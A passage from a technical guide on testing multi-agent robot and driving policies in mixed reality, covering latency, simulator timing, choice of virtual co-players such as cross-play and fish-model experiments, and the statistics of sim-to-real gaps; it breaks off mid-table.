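Simulated sensing is cheaper and is enough to support a claim about driving or coordination. However, if the virtual sensors are perfect, the test contains no perception errors. Testers can add errors, as Ahmad and colleagues did when they shifted position readings by up to 5 m and speed-sensor readings by a random amount. Collisions increased until they added their camera- and laser-based perception system to the controller. Such a test covers only the kinds of error the testers thought of.

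The choice also affects what a team can learn from a failure. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes tests of a learned policy that steers a small aircraft towards another one using a camera. When an early flight failed, either the detection software or the policy could have been responsible. Any team could face this problem, although this policy controlled only one agent. To remove the detector from the test, the researchers calculated where a stationary virtual target would appear in the camera image and passed the bounding box directly to the tracking filter. The aircraft, filter and policy were unchanged.

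The aircraft flew through the virtual target in five of six attempts, which showed that the policy could control the real aircraft. Earlier flights had supplied data at only 10 to 20 Hz, and raising the rate to the 40 to 50 Hz used in training also helped. The sixth attempt remained unexplained because nobody had logged the filter's estimate. In a later attempt with a real target, the detector locked onto a bird or another aircraft. The tests with a virtual target could not have revealed this fault because the target's data bypassed the detector.

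A team can test a multi-agent policy in the same sequence, first with perfect information about the virtual agents and then with those agents injected into the sensor data, and compare the two sets of runs. If success drops only after injection, the team should examine perception before retraining the policy.

### How delay changes the result

Suppose a car's position reaches the simulator 100 ms late and the software does not extrapolate. A 22 cm model car moving at 0.75 m/s travels 7.5 cm in that time, so its virtual twin trails it by about a third of its length. A full-size car's twin at 30 m/s is 3 m behind, roughly two thirds of a car length. A link that is fast enough in the laboratory may therefore be too slow for the test track.

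The quoted latency of a link is usually only part of the total delay. Quan and colleagues measured less than 50 ms between their vehicle and the simulator, but at 10 reports a second, the latest report can age another 100 ms before the next one arrives. Running the simulator and policy and sending the command back add further delay. The other cars keep moving meanwhile, so the error in the gap between two approaching cars is the total delay multiplied by their closing speed.

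If the test set-up responds more slowly than the deployed system will, the delay makes a policy look worse than it is. For example, a slow link can make the car brake late and hit a virtual car it would otherwise have avoided. Training may not have prepared the policy for such a delay. Samak and colleagues varied message delays during training by at most 20 ms, so a 100 ms link would be well outside that range.

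The same delay can also hide collisions. If a virtual car crosses in front of the 22 cm model car and gets clear while the twin's front bumper is still 5 cm short of the virtual car's path, the simulator records a near miss. But the physical car is 7.5 cm ahead of its twin, so its bumper is already 2.5 cm into that path, and two real cars would have collided.

Virtual co-players can also make the policy look better than it is if the simulator gives them each other's positions instantly and without loss. Deployed vehicles would have to wait for radio messages, so they could not get out of the way as soon.

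The team should measure the delays in the test and in the deployed system and match them as closely as it can, separately for each direction of the link and for the messages between virtual agents. If the deployed system's camera processing and radio messages take 80 ms, a test with no delay is too easy, and a test with 100 ms has 20 ms too much.

### Keeping the simulator in real time

A simulator that runs on its own can pause while the policy computes. In a mixed-reality test, the physical car keeps moving during that time, so one second in the simulator has to take one second of real time. Quan and colleagues note that the load from graphics and other software affects how quickly a simulator advances.

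Suppose each 20 ms step takes 25 ms to compute. The virtual world then runs at 80% of real speed, and after 30 seconds its clock is 6 seconds behind. Virtual cars that should travel at 0.75 m/s cross the junction at 0.6 m/s, so the physical car has more time to avoid them. A physical car driving at 0.75 m/s moves at about 0.94 m/s when measured in virtual time, so the virtual cars have less time to avoid it.

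Each virtual agent adds computation, so the simulation is most likely to slow down in the busiest scenes. A team that compares a scene of five vehicles with one of twelve could mistake the slower traffic for good behaviour by the policy. The team should find the largest scene that the computer can run on time, leave some spare capacity and switch off any graphics that the sensors don't need.

The simulator's average speed can hide short stalls. If the simulator freezes for 200 ms and then catches up, it may still finish the run on time, but a full-size physical car at 30 m/s will have driven 6 m while the virtual traffic stood still. The log should therefore record the real and simulated time of every step.

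A related error occurs when the clocks on different computers disagree. The extrapolation formula needs the age of the last position report, which the software calculates by subtracting the car's timestamp from the simulator's clock. If the car's clock is 50 ms fast, the report seems 50 ms newer than it is, and at 30 m/s the twin ends up 1.5 m too far back. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes a direct check, in which one physical event triggers a timestamp on each computer. The timestamps in that system differed by about 3 microseconds on average and never by more than 13, which is negligible for a car. The same check on ordinary unsynchronised computers could reveal an offset large enough to ruin a test.

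### Checks to run before scoring a policy

A team can test most of the connection without the policy. For example, it can drive the physical car by hand past marks on the floor, record the run and replay it into the simulator. The car's virtual twin should pass the same marks at the same times. The route should include left and right turns, a full circle to test the heading and a slow pass beside the taped outline of a virtual car. Each replay should produce the same twin path and the same collisions. If the replays differ, the timing or the simulator is adding variation that will later look like variation in the policy.

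The next check replaces the physical car with its own simulation but leaves the link in place. The simulated car runs on a separate computer, sends position reports at the usual rate and receives commands over the same network. This helps separate the effect of the link from that of the hardware. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 90% of runs in plain simulation, 80% with the simulated car behind the link and 65% with the physical car. The link then accounts for about 10 percentage points of the loss, and changing to the physical car for about 15. The split is approximate, because the same delay may affect a car with slow steering more. Neither simulated condition needs the physical car, so the team can run both many times overnight and get precise figures.

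Abou-Chakra and colleagues can make this comparison easily because they can disconnect the real arm and leave everything else running. They tested four versions of a policy with and without the arm. The versions ranked in the same order by success rate both ways, although the rates themselves could differ.

The team should then add known delays, for example 25, 50 and 100 ms, to the existing delay and measure the success rate at each. The simulated car is again the easiest way to do this. If the success rate barely changes, the existing delay is probably harmless. If an extra 25 ms causes many more collisions, the team needs a faster link, or at least needs to report the delay with every result. The team should delay the position reports and the commands separately, because late reports also put the twin in the wrong place when the simulator checks for collisions.

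During all these runs, and the scored trials later, the software should log:

- a sequence number for every message, so that gaps reveal dropped ones
- the age of the position data each time the policy acts
- any jump in position that the car could not physically have made
- every observation and command, along with the output of any filter between them.

Dropped messages matter more when reports are infrequent. Quan and colleagues use a protocol that does not resend lost messages, but they say almost none were lost. At 10 reports a second, each lost message would force the software to extrapolate for another 100 ms. The car's top speed sets a simple limit on how far its position can jump between reports. At 50 reports a second, a car moving at 0.75 m/s covers 1.5 cm between reports, so a 10 cm jump would imply a speed of 5 m/s. With several cars, a jump may mean that the cameras have confused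 two of them, which is why Mitchell and colleagues planned a different marker pattern for each car.

The team also has to decide in advance which faults make a run invalid, such as a position report more than 150 ms old or a simulator stall of more than 50 ms. It must apply those limits to successful runs as well as crashes. If testers inspect the logs only after a crash, they will discard some failures because of these faults but keep successes that had the same faults, and the policy's measured success rate will be too high.

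## Choosing how the virtual agents behave

Once the physical and virtual environments are linked, the team has to decide how the virtual agents will behave. The physical car's motors and tyres make only its own side of each encounter realistic. A virtual car brakes, swerves or waits according to its policy, which is a model of whoever the physical car will meet after deployment. If the virtual cars always wait at a junction where real drivers would push in, the physical car will look safer than it is.

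At the Clemson intersection, all four cars ran the same trained policy. This is the right test for a warehouse fleet from a single supplier, but the success rates are a poor guide to how the cars would perform among another company's vehicles.

### Five kinds of virtual co-player

| Virtual co-players | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested policy | Failures within a fleet that runs one policy | Habits that work only among copies |
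| Policies from other training runs | Habits that depended on chance in training | Behaviour that this training method never produces |
| Rule-based agents | Trouble with simple, predictable behaviour | Negotiation, hesitation and mistakes |
| Models fitted to recorded behaviour | Trouble with typical people, animals or machines | Rare behaviour, and reactions to a machine that was not in the recordings |
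| Adversaries trained to cause failure | Weaknesses that ordinary encounters seldom expose | How often those failures would happen |

Rule-based agents make failures easy to investigate because a tester can read the rule that made a virtual car brake, but they often all behave alike. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation* (2023) criticises earlier work for training and testing robots among simulated pedestrians that behave too uniformly. It concludes that many published results misrepresent how well the policies generalise, although its own tests were also in simulation.

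A fitted model learns from recordings how a person or machine responds to a situation. A replayed recording can't react, so a replayed car would drive straight through a physical car that stopped in its path. According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), researchers working on cooperation with people usually pair the policy with "human proxies" trained on demonstrations, or with real people when they are available.

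An adversarial virtual agent earns reward when the tested policy fails. It needs limits on its speed, acceleration and manoeuvres, or it will learn to ram the physical car's twin. The tested policy's failure rate against this agent can't be used to estimate its failure rate in ordinary traffic unless the team reweights the results by how often such behaviour occurs there.

### Two teams that pass on different sides

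Testing with copies can hide a serious failure. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with robots that swerve to avoid each other. Suppose developers A and B each train a pair of robots to pass head-on in a narrow corridor. A's robots learn to swerve to their own left, and B's to their own right. Each pair passes safely. The reward favours neither side, so each pair learned its side by chance.

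When one of A's robots meets one of B's, the first swerves to its left and the second to its right. Because they are facing each other, they end up on the same side of the corridor and collide. The success rates form a cross-play matrix:

| | Second robot from A | Second robot from B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot from A | 100% | 0% |
| First robot from B | 0% | 100% |

The scores on the diagonal come from self-play, which pairs policies that trained together, and the others come from cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. If A's engineers test one physical robot against a virtual copy, they get only the score in the top-left cell. Running more trials or adding a second physical robot with the same policy would not reveal the problem.

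With S training runs, the matrix has S × S cells. The self-play score is the average of the S cells on the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the other S(S − 1). Each pair of runs fills two cells because either policy can control the first robot. In a mixed-reality test, the team must also record which policy controls the physical robot, since a policy that leaves little room for late braking may succeed only when it controls a virtual robot.

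Over many training runs, about half the robots would learn each side, so they would crash in about half of cross-play encounters. A single extra run has a 50% chance of learning the same side as the tested policy and so missing the problem. With five extra runs, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Traffic law settles which side of the road to use, but it may not settle how large a gap a car needs to merge, or which car moves first when several reach an unmarked junction together. Policies can learn arbitrary habits for these situations too.

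### Zero-shot coordination

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination, the problem of training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. In zero-shot transfer, the hardware is new rather than the partner. One motivating example in the paper was traffic in which autonomous vehicles from several firms must interact.

Their main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange hints. The maximum score is 25. For each training method, they trained twelve policies with different random seeds and network designs, then paired every policy with every other.

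| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so testing policies with copies of themselves could not have distinguished the best method from the worst. Policies trained with the standard method had developed private codes. One player might hint at a colour to mean "I will discard my first card", while a partner from another training run would take the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

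Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which randomly relabels equivalent options for each agent during training. In the corridor, this would mean showing one robot a mirror image of the scene in some episodes. Always swerving left would then cause crashes during training, so the robots would have to learn something that works on either side, such as slowing down. They may take a little longer to pass each other, but two robots trained separately can both learn this behavior. However, Treutlein and colleagues showed that several incompatible solutions can be equally good under other-play, so separate training runs may still produce different ones.

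Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two policies. The other-play policy averaged 15.75 points with these players. A strong self-play policy averaged 9.15, even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed only in their random seed. Its high score with such similar policies therefore did not mean that it could cooperate with people.

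A policy trained only among copies of itself can still work around robots that behave differently. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), six simulated robots with such a policy steered around two that did not react to them. However, those two drove in straight lines at a fixed speed, so the six did not have to predict any turns.

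### Other training runs as stand-ins for other developers

Two companies that use the same published algorithm will still write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences cause extra failures. They made 22 versions of an other-play program by changing details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. They trained each version with eight random seeds, then discarded eleven whose policies scored too low even in self-play.

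Among the remaining eleven, policies averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from other seeds of the same version and 4.85 points (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from other versions. Any difference was too small to detect, which supports using extra seeds from a team's own code to represent other developers who use the same algorithm.

The evidence comes from one simulated game and one basic training algorithm. A single research group wrote all the versions, and all of them used other-play, which is meant to prevent arbitrary habits. A rival company with a different algorithm or reward could still produce an incompatible policy. One version had three seeds that were noticeably weaker than the rest, so a team that tests with only one or two seeds may get an unrepresentative result.

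*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs each tested agent with 40 agents from four other training methods, none of which was designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. It does this because cross-play among agents trained with the same algorithm is not rigorous enough on its own. A team that expects its vehicles to meet other companies' products needs similarly varied virtual agents.

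### Testing models of fish with live guppies

A fitted model may reproduce recorded behaviour accurately but still respond wrongly to a new robot. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, checked for this problem with live guppies. Their robot is a 3D-printed fish in a tank one metre square, and magnets connect it to a wheeled machine underneath. The robot's task is to lead a guppy back and forth between two goals in opposite corners, and a learned policy chooses the robot's turning direction once a second.

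The researchers trained a separate policy with each of four simulated fish:

- The "follow" fish swims at constant speed and always turns towards the robot.
- The "zone" fish moves away from a very close neighbour, lines up with one slightly further off and approaches a more distant one.
- The "force" fish adjusts its speed and direction to keep a preferred distance and align with its neighbour.
- The neural-network fish learned its movements from recordings of live guppies.

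They then ran each policy in 18 live trials of 15 minutes, for a total of 72 trials and 18 hours of interaction. They also ran 18 simulated trials per policy, using the fish model that policy had trained with.

The main measure was the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and live results. With 18 trials on each side, it can be calculated by sorting both sets of goal counts, pairing them in order and averaging the differences:

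W = (1/18) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th lowest simulated and live counts. A distance of 10 means the paired results differ by 10 goals on average.

| Fish model used in training | Average goals in simulation | Average goals with live fish | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |
| Force | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Zone | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Follow | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |

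The neural network came closest to the live fish. The confidence intervals for the force and zone models overlap, so their order is less certain. In simulation, the neural-network policy reached only about 12 goals per trial, which left less room for a large drop. But the neural network also ranked first on average across nine other measures, including the fish's speed and its distance from the robot.

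Comparing only averages would have missed much of the neural network's error. Its simulated and live averages differ by only about one goal, but the Wasserstein distance is 7.8 because live guppies varied much more than simulated ones. Some live guppies followed the robot closely, while others kept further away. None of the four models reproduced this variety or the long periods in which live guppies stayed still.

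The policy that worked best with live fish was trained with the force model, even though that model greatly exaggerated how readily guppies follow. A policy's success therefore doesn't prove that the virtual agents it trained with were realistic. Training with the follow model produced an even simpler tactic, in which the robot drove to the goal and waited. This sometimes worked with real guppies, although the robot's movements didn't depend on where the fish was.

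Hocke and colleagues also tested every policy with every fish model in simulation. Results differed from those expected by at most 1.22 goals with the model used in training, but by 7.9 to 47.5 goals with a different model. To check whether chance in training could explain this, they trained five more policies per model. The variance between models was about 134 times the variance between policies trained on the same model. Each policy had learned to lead the simulated fish it was trained with, and that skill did not carry over to the other models.

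### From fish to traffic and robot teams

Developers of traffic models can use the same method by training a policy against the model, running it with real people and comparing their responses with those of the modelled drivers. A merging test could measure the gap each driver leaves, who goes first and how long the merge takes. These outcomes occur in every run, as goals did for the fish, but crashes would probably be too rare to compare in 18 trials. Human drivers could take part safely from driving simulators, as they do in the Tsinghua testbed, though they may take more risks in a simulator than on a road.

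The fish results do not show that a neural network is the best model for drivers. Hocke and colleagues had not tuned the zone and force models for guppies, and both were originally meant for groups. The experiment also involved only one robot and one fish, and a model that is accurate for pairs could be wrong for groups. At a junction with four cars, for example, a driver may respond to two others at once. Drivers also often compete for the same gap, whereas a guppy has no destination that conflicts with the robot's.

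The neural network was trained on pairs of live fish and then used with a robot that moved differently. It still came closest to real behaviour, which is encouraging for traffic models, because they usually learn from people driving among other people. But drivers may learn that an autonomous car always yields and start to cut in front of it. A team would need new recordings after deployment to detect that change.

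Robot teams may not need a fitted model if the other supplier will share its control software. The virtual agent can then run that software directly, leaving only the agent's body and sensors to model.

### Social agents and generalisation in SMART

SMART, a platform from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, combines a simulator with small physical robots. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *From Multi-agent to Multi-robot*, used it to compare six learning methods on lane changes and crossings. They also built a rule-based "social agent" to represent a human driver. It follows the car in front, with acceleration:

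a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. On an empty road the last term almost disappears, so the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks, that term grows and the car brakes. The desired gap increases with speed and reaction time, and the researchers add random noise to it to represent drivers' perception errors.

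In simulation, replacing just one of the learned robots with this social agent increased collisions for most of the methods, even though the agent's behaviour was fairly simple. One method, MAAC, still had a low collision rate in the crossing task.

Liang and colleagues then tested the six methods on physical robots, apparently without the social agent. MAAC again had the lowest collision rate, at 15%, which they attribute to training that rewards varied actions. DQN collided in every physical episode, compared with only about 2% of simulated ones. Its low simulated rate was misleading because one robot had learned to drive at minimum speed until the episode ended instead of changing lanes. The reported physical rates should be treated as approximate because they do not exactly fit the stated 24 episodes per method.

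*From Agents to Robots* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the platform that adds a measure of generalisation, based on how a policy performs when the environment changes and when the other agents' policies change. Testing both matters because the changes can combine. A car might cope with a slippery floor among copies of itself, and with late-yielding drivers on a dry floor, but crash when a driver yields late on a slippery floor. A team can look for such combinations by testing every cell of a grid with environments as rows and types of co-player as columns. A single score for the whole grid is useful for ranking policies, but the team needs the results from individual cells to find the cause of a failure.

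### Assembling a set of co-players

A team can build its set of virtual agents in six steps.

1. List everyone the deployed agent is likely to meet. Besides copies, the list may include people, other companies' machines and vehicles in the team's own fleet that still run an older version of the policy. Use the real software for any of these whenever it is available.

2. Collect several examples of each type. For other training runs, five is a reasonable minimum given the corridor calculation above. For rule-based drivers, vary the reaction time and desired gap from one agent to the next, so that the test includes impatient and hesitant drivers as well as average ones. The driving simulator *SMARTS* (2020), a different platform from SMART, keeps a growing "Social Agent Zoo" of such co-players.

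3. Before training starts, set some co-players aside for testing. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests from DeepMind (2021), works this way: trained agents meet unfamiliar ones in varying proportions. The team should hold out at least one whole type, such as the fitted human model, because a new seed of a familiar type may be too similar to those used in training. If engineers retrain the policy after studying its failures with a held-out co-player, they need a new one for the next test.

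4. Run the full set in plain simulation, where trials are cheap. With three virtual cars and five types of co-player, there are 35 possible mixtures, even before counting who starts where. It is simplest to begin with all three cars of one type and then change one at a time. Mixed groups matter because an agent may have to cooperate with familiar teammates and strangers at once, a situation that Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) study in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* with groups of up to five.

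5. Repeat selected mixtures with the physical agent. These should include copies as a baseline, the held-out type and the realistic mixture that caused the most failures in simulation. Mixtures with many near misses are also worth repeating, since a slightly late brake could turn them into collisions. Keep the starting positions and link settings the same, so that differences between mixtures are easier to attribute to the co-players.

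6. Report the number of runs and failures for each type, and keep adversaries separate from ordinary traffic. Count collisions between two virtual agents separately as well, because a badly written rule could cause them without any error by the tested policy. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of runs with copies but only 60% with policies from other training runs. If copies make up 80% of the runs, its average is about 90%, and if they make up half, it is 79%. The policy is the same in both cases, and only the tester's choice of co-players has changed.

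## Running the trials and interpreting the measured gap

Once the testbed and co-players are ready, the team scores the policy on the same scenarios in plain simulation and in mixed reality. The difference between the two scores is the measured gap. A small gap isn't necessarily a good result, because a policy that crashes constantly in both conditions also has one, and so may a policy whose score comes mostly from virtual cars.

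### Preparing and running the trials

The team freezes the policy's trained weights before the first scored run and keeps them fixed until the last run is over. The freeze should also cover any filter or safety layer that can alter a command, and the way the policy picks its actions. Many learned policies output a probability distribution over actions, and the software can either draw an action at random from it or always take the most likely one. When Samak and colleagues finished training, their intersection policy had an entropy (a measure of this randomness) of about 1.2, while the racing policies had less than 0.05. A team that drew random actions in simulation but took the most likely ones on the car could measure a gap even if the car behaved exactly as simulated.

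The team then writes down what counts as a success, when a run ends, how it will calculate the gap and how many runs it will do. It fixes the number of runs in advance because people tend to stop when the results look good. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has about a 25% chance of succeeding in at least 13 of 16 runs. If the team repeats a disappointing set of 16 and reports the better set, that chance rises to 43%. Stopping early for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a broken charger, does no harm as long as the team reports every completed run.

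Each starting position should appear in both conditions. In the Clemson intersection task, every car resets independently, which makes the starts highly random. Sixteen random starts in simulation might happen to be easier than another sixteen in mixed reality, and the difference would look like a sim-to-real gap. Reusing the starts avoids this and also makes the comparison more precise. Imagine 100 starts, each tried once in both conditions:

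| | Succeeds in mixed reality | Fails in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 68 | 12 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 18 |

The success rate drops from 80% to 70%. The standard error of this 10-point drop, its typical error due to chance, is about 3.6 points when both conditions use the same starts and would be about 6.1 points with different random starts in each. Nobody can place a car in exactly the planned position, so it is easiest to place the physical car first, measure its position and start the matching simulated run from there.

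Rotating the physical role shows whether a result depends on which agent has the real body. This was essential in the Clemson race because each car learned its own policy from its own experience. If only car 1 had been physical, car 2's policy would never have driven real hardware. Dividing 16 runs evenly gives each car eight physical runs in the race or four at the intersection. If the same machine fills every role, a fault such as a worn tyre affects all the results, so a team with several machines should rotate those too. It should also shuffle the order of the runs so that policy A doesn't always run in the morning and policy B in the afternoon on a weaker battery.

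The team should log the time of and reason for every human intervention, such as an emergency stop or a push back into the lane. If 100 runs include 80 successes, 12 failures and 8 emergency stops, the success rate is 87% when the stopped runs are left out and 80% when they count as failures. A stop should count as a failure if the operator pressed the button because the policy seemed about to cause a crash, but not if the reason was a visitor walking onto the track. The team should set these rules before the trials and publish the number of stops of each kind, so that readers can recalculate the rate.

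### The Clemson results

Samak and colleagues tested four methods in each of their two tasks, the four-car intersection and the two-car race. Three were learned policies trained with no, low or high domain randomisation. The high setting doubled the size of every variation in the low setting. In the race, these variations included the car's centre of mass, by up to 5 cm in the low setting, and the stiffness of its suspension and tyres. The fourth method, Follow the Gap, is a hand-written rule that steers towards the widest opening between obstacles.

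For each task, the researchers ran each method 16 times in simulation and 16 times in mixed reality. They measured success at the intersection or wins in the race, total reward, and duration in time steps. They combined the results of all four cars at the intersection but kept the results of the two racing cars separate.

| Method | Intersection success | Intersection gap | Wins per racing car | Racing gap |
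|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low randomisation | Up to 80% | 4.12% | About 35–47% | 2.88% |
| No randomisation | Above 45% on average | 9.38% | About 30–45% | 6.88% |
| High randomisation | Up to 40% | 33.85% | Below 25% | 8.98% |
| Follow the Gap | Below 30% | 16.01% | More than with high randomisation | 13.48% |

Low randomisation performed best and had the smallest gap in both tasks. At the intersection, it earned up to 9 reward points, and most runs lasted 500 to 600 steps. Without randomisation, the policy averaged a little over 6 points, and a few runs ended early in collisions. Follow the Gap earned fewer than 5.

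Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving* proposes domain randomisation to narrow the gap for other multi-agent driving policies. At Clemson, however, the high setting made the intersection gap more than three times as large as with no randomisation, though it widened the race gap by only about 2 points. The right amount therefore seems to depend on the task, so a team should test several levels instead of assuming that more is safer. It should also train each level several times, because one lucky or unlucky run could change how the levels rank.

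The gap is useful only alongside the two scores it comes from, because some poor policies in the table also have fairly small gaps. With high randomisation, each racing car won fewer than a quarter of its races, so more than half the races had no winner. Yet the gap was only 8.98%, smaller than that of Follow the Gap, which won more often. At the intersection, Follow the Gap was the least successful method in both conditions, but its gap was less than half that of the high-randomisation policy. A car that never moves would have a success rate of 0% in both simulation and mixed reality, and so a gap of zero.

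### What the 2.9% figure means

In their abstract, Samak and colleagues report a gap "as low as 2.9%". This is the rounded value of the 2.88% gap from the race with low randomisation, the smallest of the eight in the table. The figure compares fully simulated races with races between one physical and one virtual car, so it describes the effect of replacing one simulated car with a real one, not the gap between simulation and an all-physical race.

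The calculation behind the figure is also uncertain. For the intersection, the researchers describe the gap as the "closeness" of the simulated and real metrics. For the race, they describe it as the average difference in performance across all the metrics. They give no equation. Because wins, reward points and time steps have different units, they must have converted the differences to a common scale before averaging them. One plausible formula is:

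gap = (1/M) × Σ |real score − simulated score| / simulated score

Here M is the number of metrics. If a policy's success rate falls from 80% to 70%, its reward from 9 to 8.5 and its average run length from 550 to 545 steps, the relative differences are 12.5%, 5.6% and 0.9%, and the gap is their mean, 6.3%. A reader who saw only the 6.3% would probably not guess that the failure rate had risen from 20% to 30%.

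Without the absolute-value bars, differences in opposite directions would cancel, so a policy that earned 10% less reward and took 10% longer would appear to have no gap on those two metrics. Even with the bars, a 4.12% average over three metrics could come from a 12.4% difference in success and no difference in the other two.

Two of the three metrics, reward and duration, also measure much the same thing. The racing reward gives a car 0.01 times its speed at almost every step. A lap adds at most about 1 point, even with a new best time, and a collision subtracts 1 point. Typical totals with low randomisation were 60 to 75 points over 1,400 to 1,700 steps, so nearly all the reward came from driving fast for a long time. If a physical car kept its speed but lost more races, neither metric would change much.

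Part of the gap may come from the testbed. Samak and colleagues name errors in the car's position estimate and delays in the link as weaknesses of their method, and leave their effects for later work. These problems could have made the gap larger or, if the simulator missed collisions, smaller. To separate the testbed's effect from the car's, they would have needed a condition with a simulated car connected through the same link.

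### Averages over physical and virtual agents

At the intersection, only one of the four cars in each mixed-reality run was physical, but the score covered all four. If k of N agents are physical, the change in the combined success rate is:

(k/N) × change for physical agents + ((N − k)/N) × change for virtual agents

Suppose the physical car's success rate is 20 points lower than in simulation and the three virtual cars do as well as before. The combined rate falls by 20/4 = 5 points. A team might call that good transfer, although the only physical car failed far more often. Rotation doesn't solve this, because every run still has three virtual cars.

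Multiplying the combined drop by four gives the physical car's drop only if its failures do not cause other cars to fail. That is plausible when the car crosses a lane line, but a collision with a virtual car usually counts as a failure for both. If every extra failure were a collision with one virtual car, the combined rate would drop by 10 points instead of 5. The combined rate can also drop when the physical car has no failures, for example if it drives slowly and the virtual cars behind it swerve into each other.

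A results table should have separate rows for physical and virtual agents. It should also list separately the number of collisions between two physical agents, between two virtual agents, and between one of each. The simulated results should be split the same way. If car 3 is physical in a mixed-reality run, it should be compared with car 3 in the matching simulated run, because the average over all four simulated cars includes cars with easier starts.

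### How much sixteen runs can establish

Thirteen successes in 16 runs is a success rate of 81%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range from a small number of runs. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 95% of the time. For 13 successes in 16 runs, the interval is about 57% to 93%, so the policy may fail in as few as 7% of runs or as many as 43%.

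The gap between two such rates is even less certain. If the policy succeeded in 13 of 16 runs both in simulation and in mixed reality, the measured gap would be zero, but a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −27 to +27 percentage points, so the policy could still do much worse on the physical car. If the true success rate were 80%, two sets of 16 runs under identical conditions would differ by about 11 points on average, so a measured difference of that size does not prove a real gap.

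This makes the ranking of the Clemson methods less certain than the two decimal places suggest. If one race in 16 had a different winner, each car's win rate would change by 6.25 points. The gap is averaged over three metrics for two cars, so it would move by about 2 points, or by about 5 if the researchers measured differences relative to a win rate of around 40%. The 4-point difference between low and no randomisation in the race could therefore come from one or two races. The 33.85% gap at the intersection is harder to explain by chance.

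Simulated runs take little effort, so a team has no reason to stop at 16. With thousands of them, nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the gap comes from the mixed-reality runs. To measure the gap to within about 5 percentage points either way at a success rate near 80%, the team would then need about 250 mixed-reality runs. If it did equal numbers in both conditions, it would need about 490 of each. Matched starts can reduce these numbers if the policy usually succeeds or fails from the same starts in both conditions.

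#### Cars in the same run

Sixteen runs with four cars produce 64 individual results, but the four results from one run are not independent. The cars share a starting layout, network delays and simulator stalls, and one collision causes two failures, so when one car fails, the others in that run are more likely to have failed too. Calculating the interval from 52 successes in 64 treats the results as independent, which makes the range of 70% to 89% much too narrow.

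Statisticians describe the strength of this link with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the cars' results are unrelated and 1 if all the cars in a run always succeed or fail together. For m cars per run, the number of independent results that would carry the same information is roughly:

total results / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 64 results, four cars per run and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 26, and the interval widens to between 62% and 92%. If ρ is 1, the 64 results carry no more information than 16 independent ones.

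A team usually doesn't know ρ, so the simplest solution is to count runs instead of cars, and to call a run a success only if every car succeeds. The resulting rate is also more useful for anyone deploying the whole group. To keep a success rate per car, the team can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole runs at random from the log, recalculates the rate each time and measures how much it varies. With only 16 runs, the bootstrap gives only a rough estimate of that variation.

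Runs can also be correlated. For example, twenty runs in one afternoon share the same floor, battery and camera calibration. Spreading them over several days and recalibrating each time gives more information than doing them all in a row.

#### Runs without a failure

A policy that never fails in testing can still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level, which is about 3/n once n is larger than about 30.

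| Runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 trips, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At two minutes per run, including the reset, that would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. If one of the first 100 runs failed, the highest plausible failure rate based on those runs would be 4.7%, compared with 3% if none failed. If the team then retrained the policy, it would have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

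These limits also apply only to the conditions tested, so 300 perfect runs with one physical car do not support a 1% limit for runs with four.

### The Boston results

Ahmad and colleagues reported the best possible success rates in their mixed-reality tests. They compared their learned controller with three alternatives in traffic of 5, 10 and 12 cars. The success rate is the share of cars that reach their destination without a collision. The table shows the averages, with the reported spread after the ± sign.

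| Controller | 5 cars | 10 cars | 12 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
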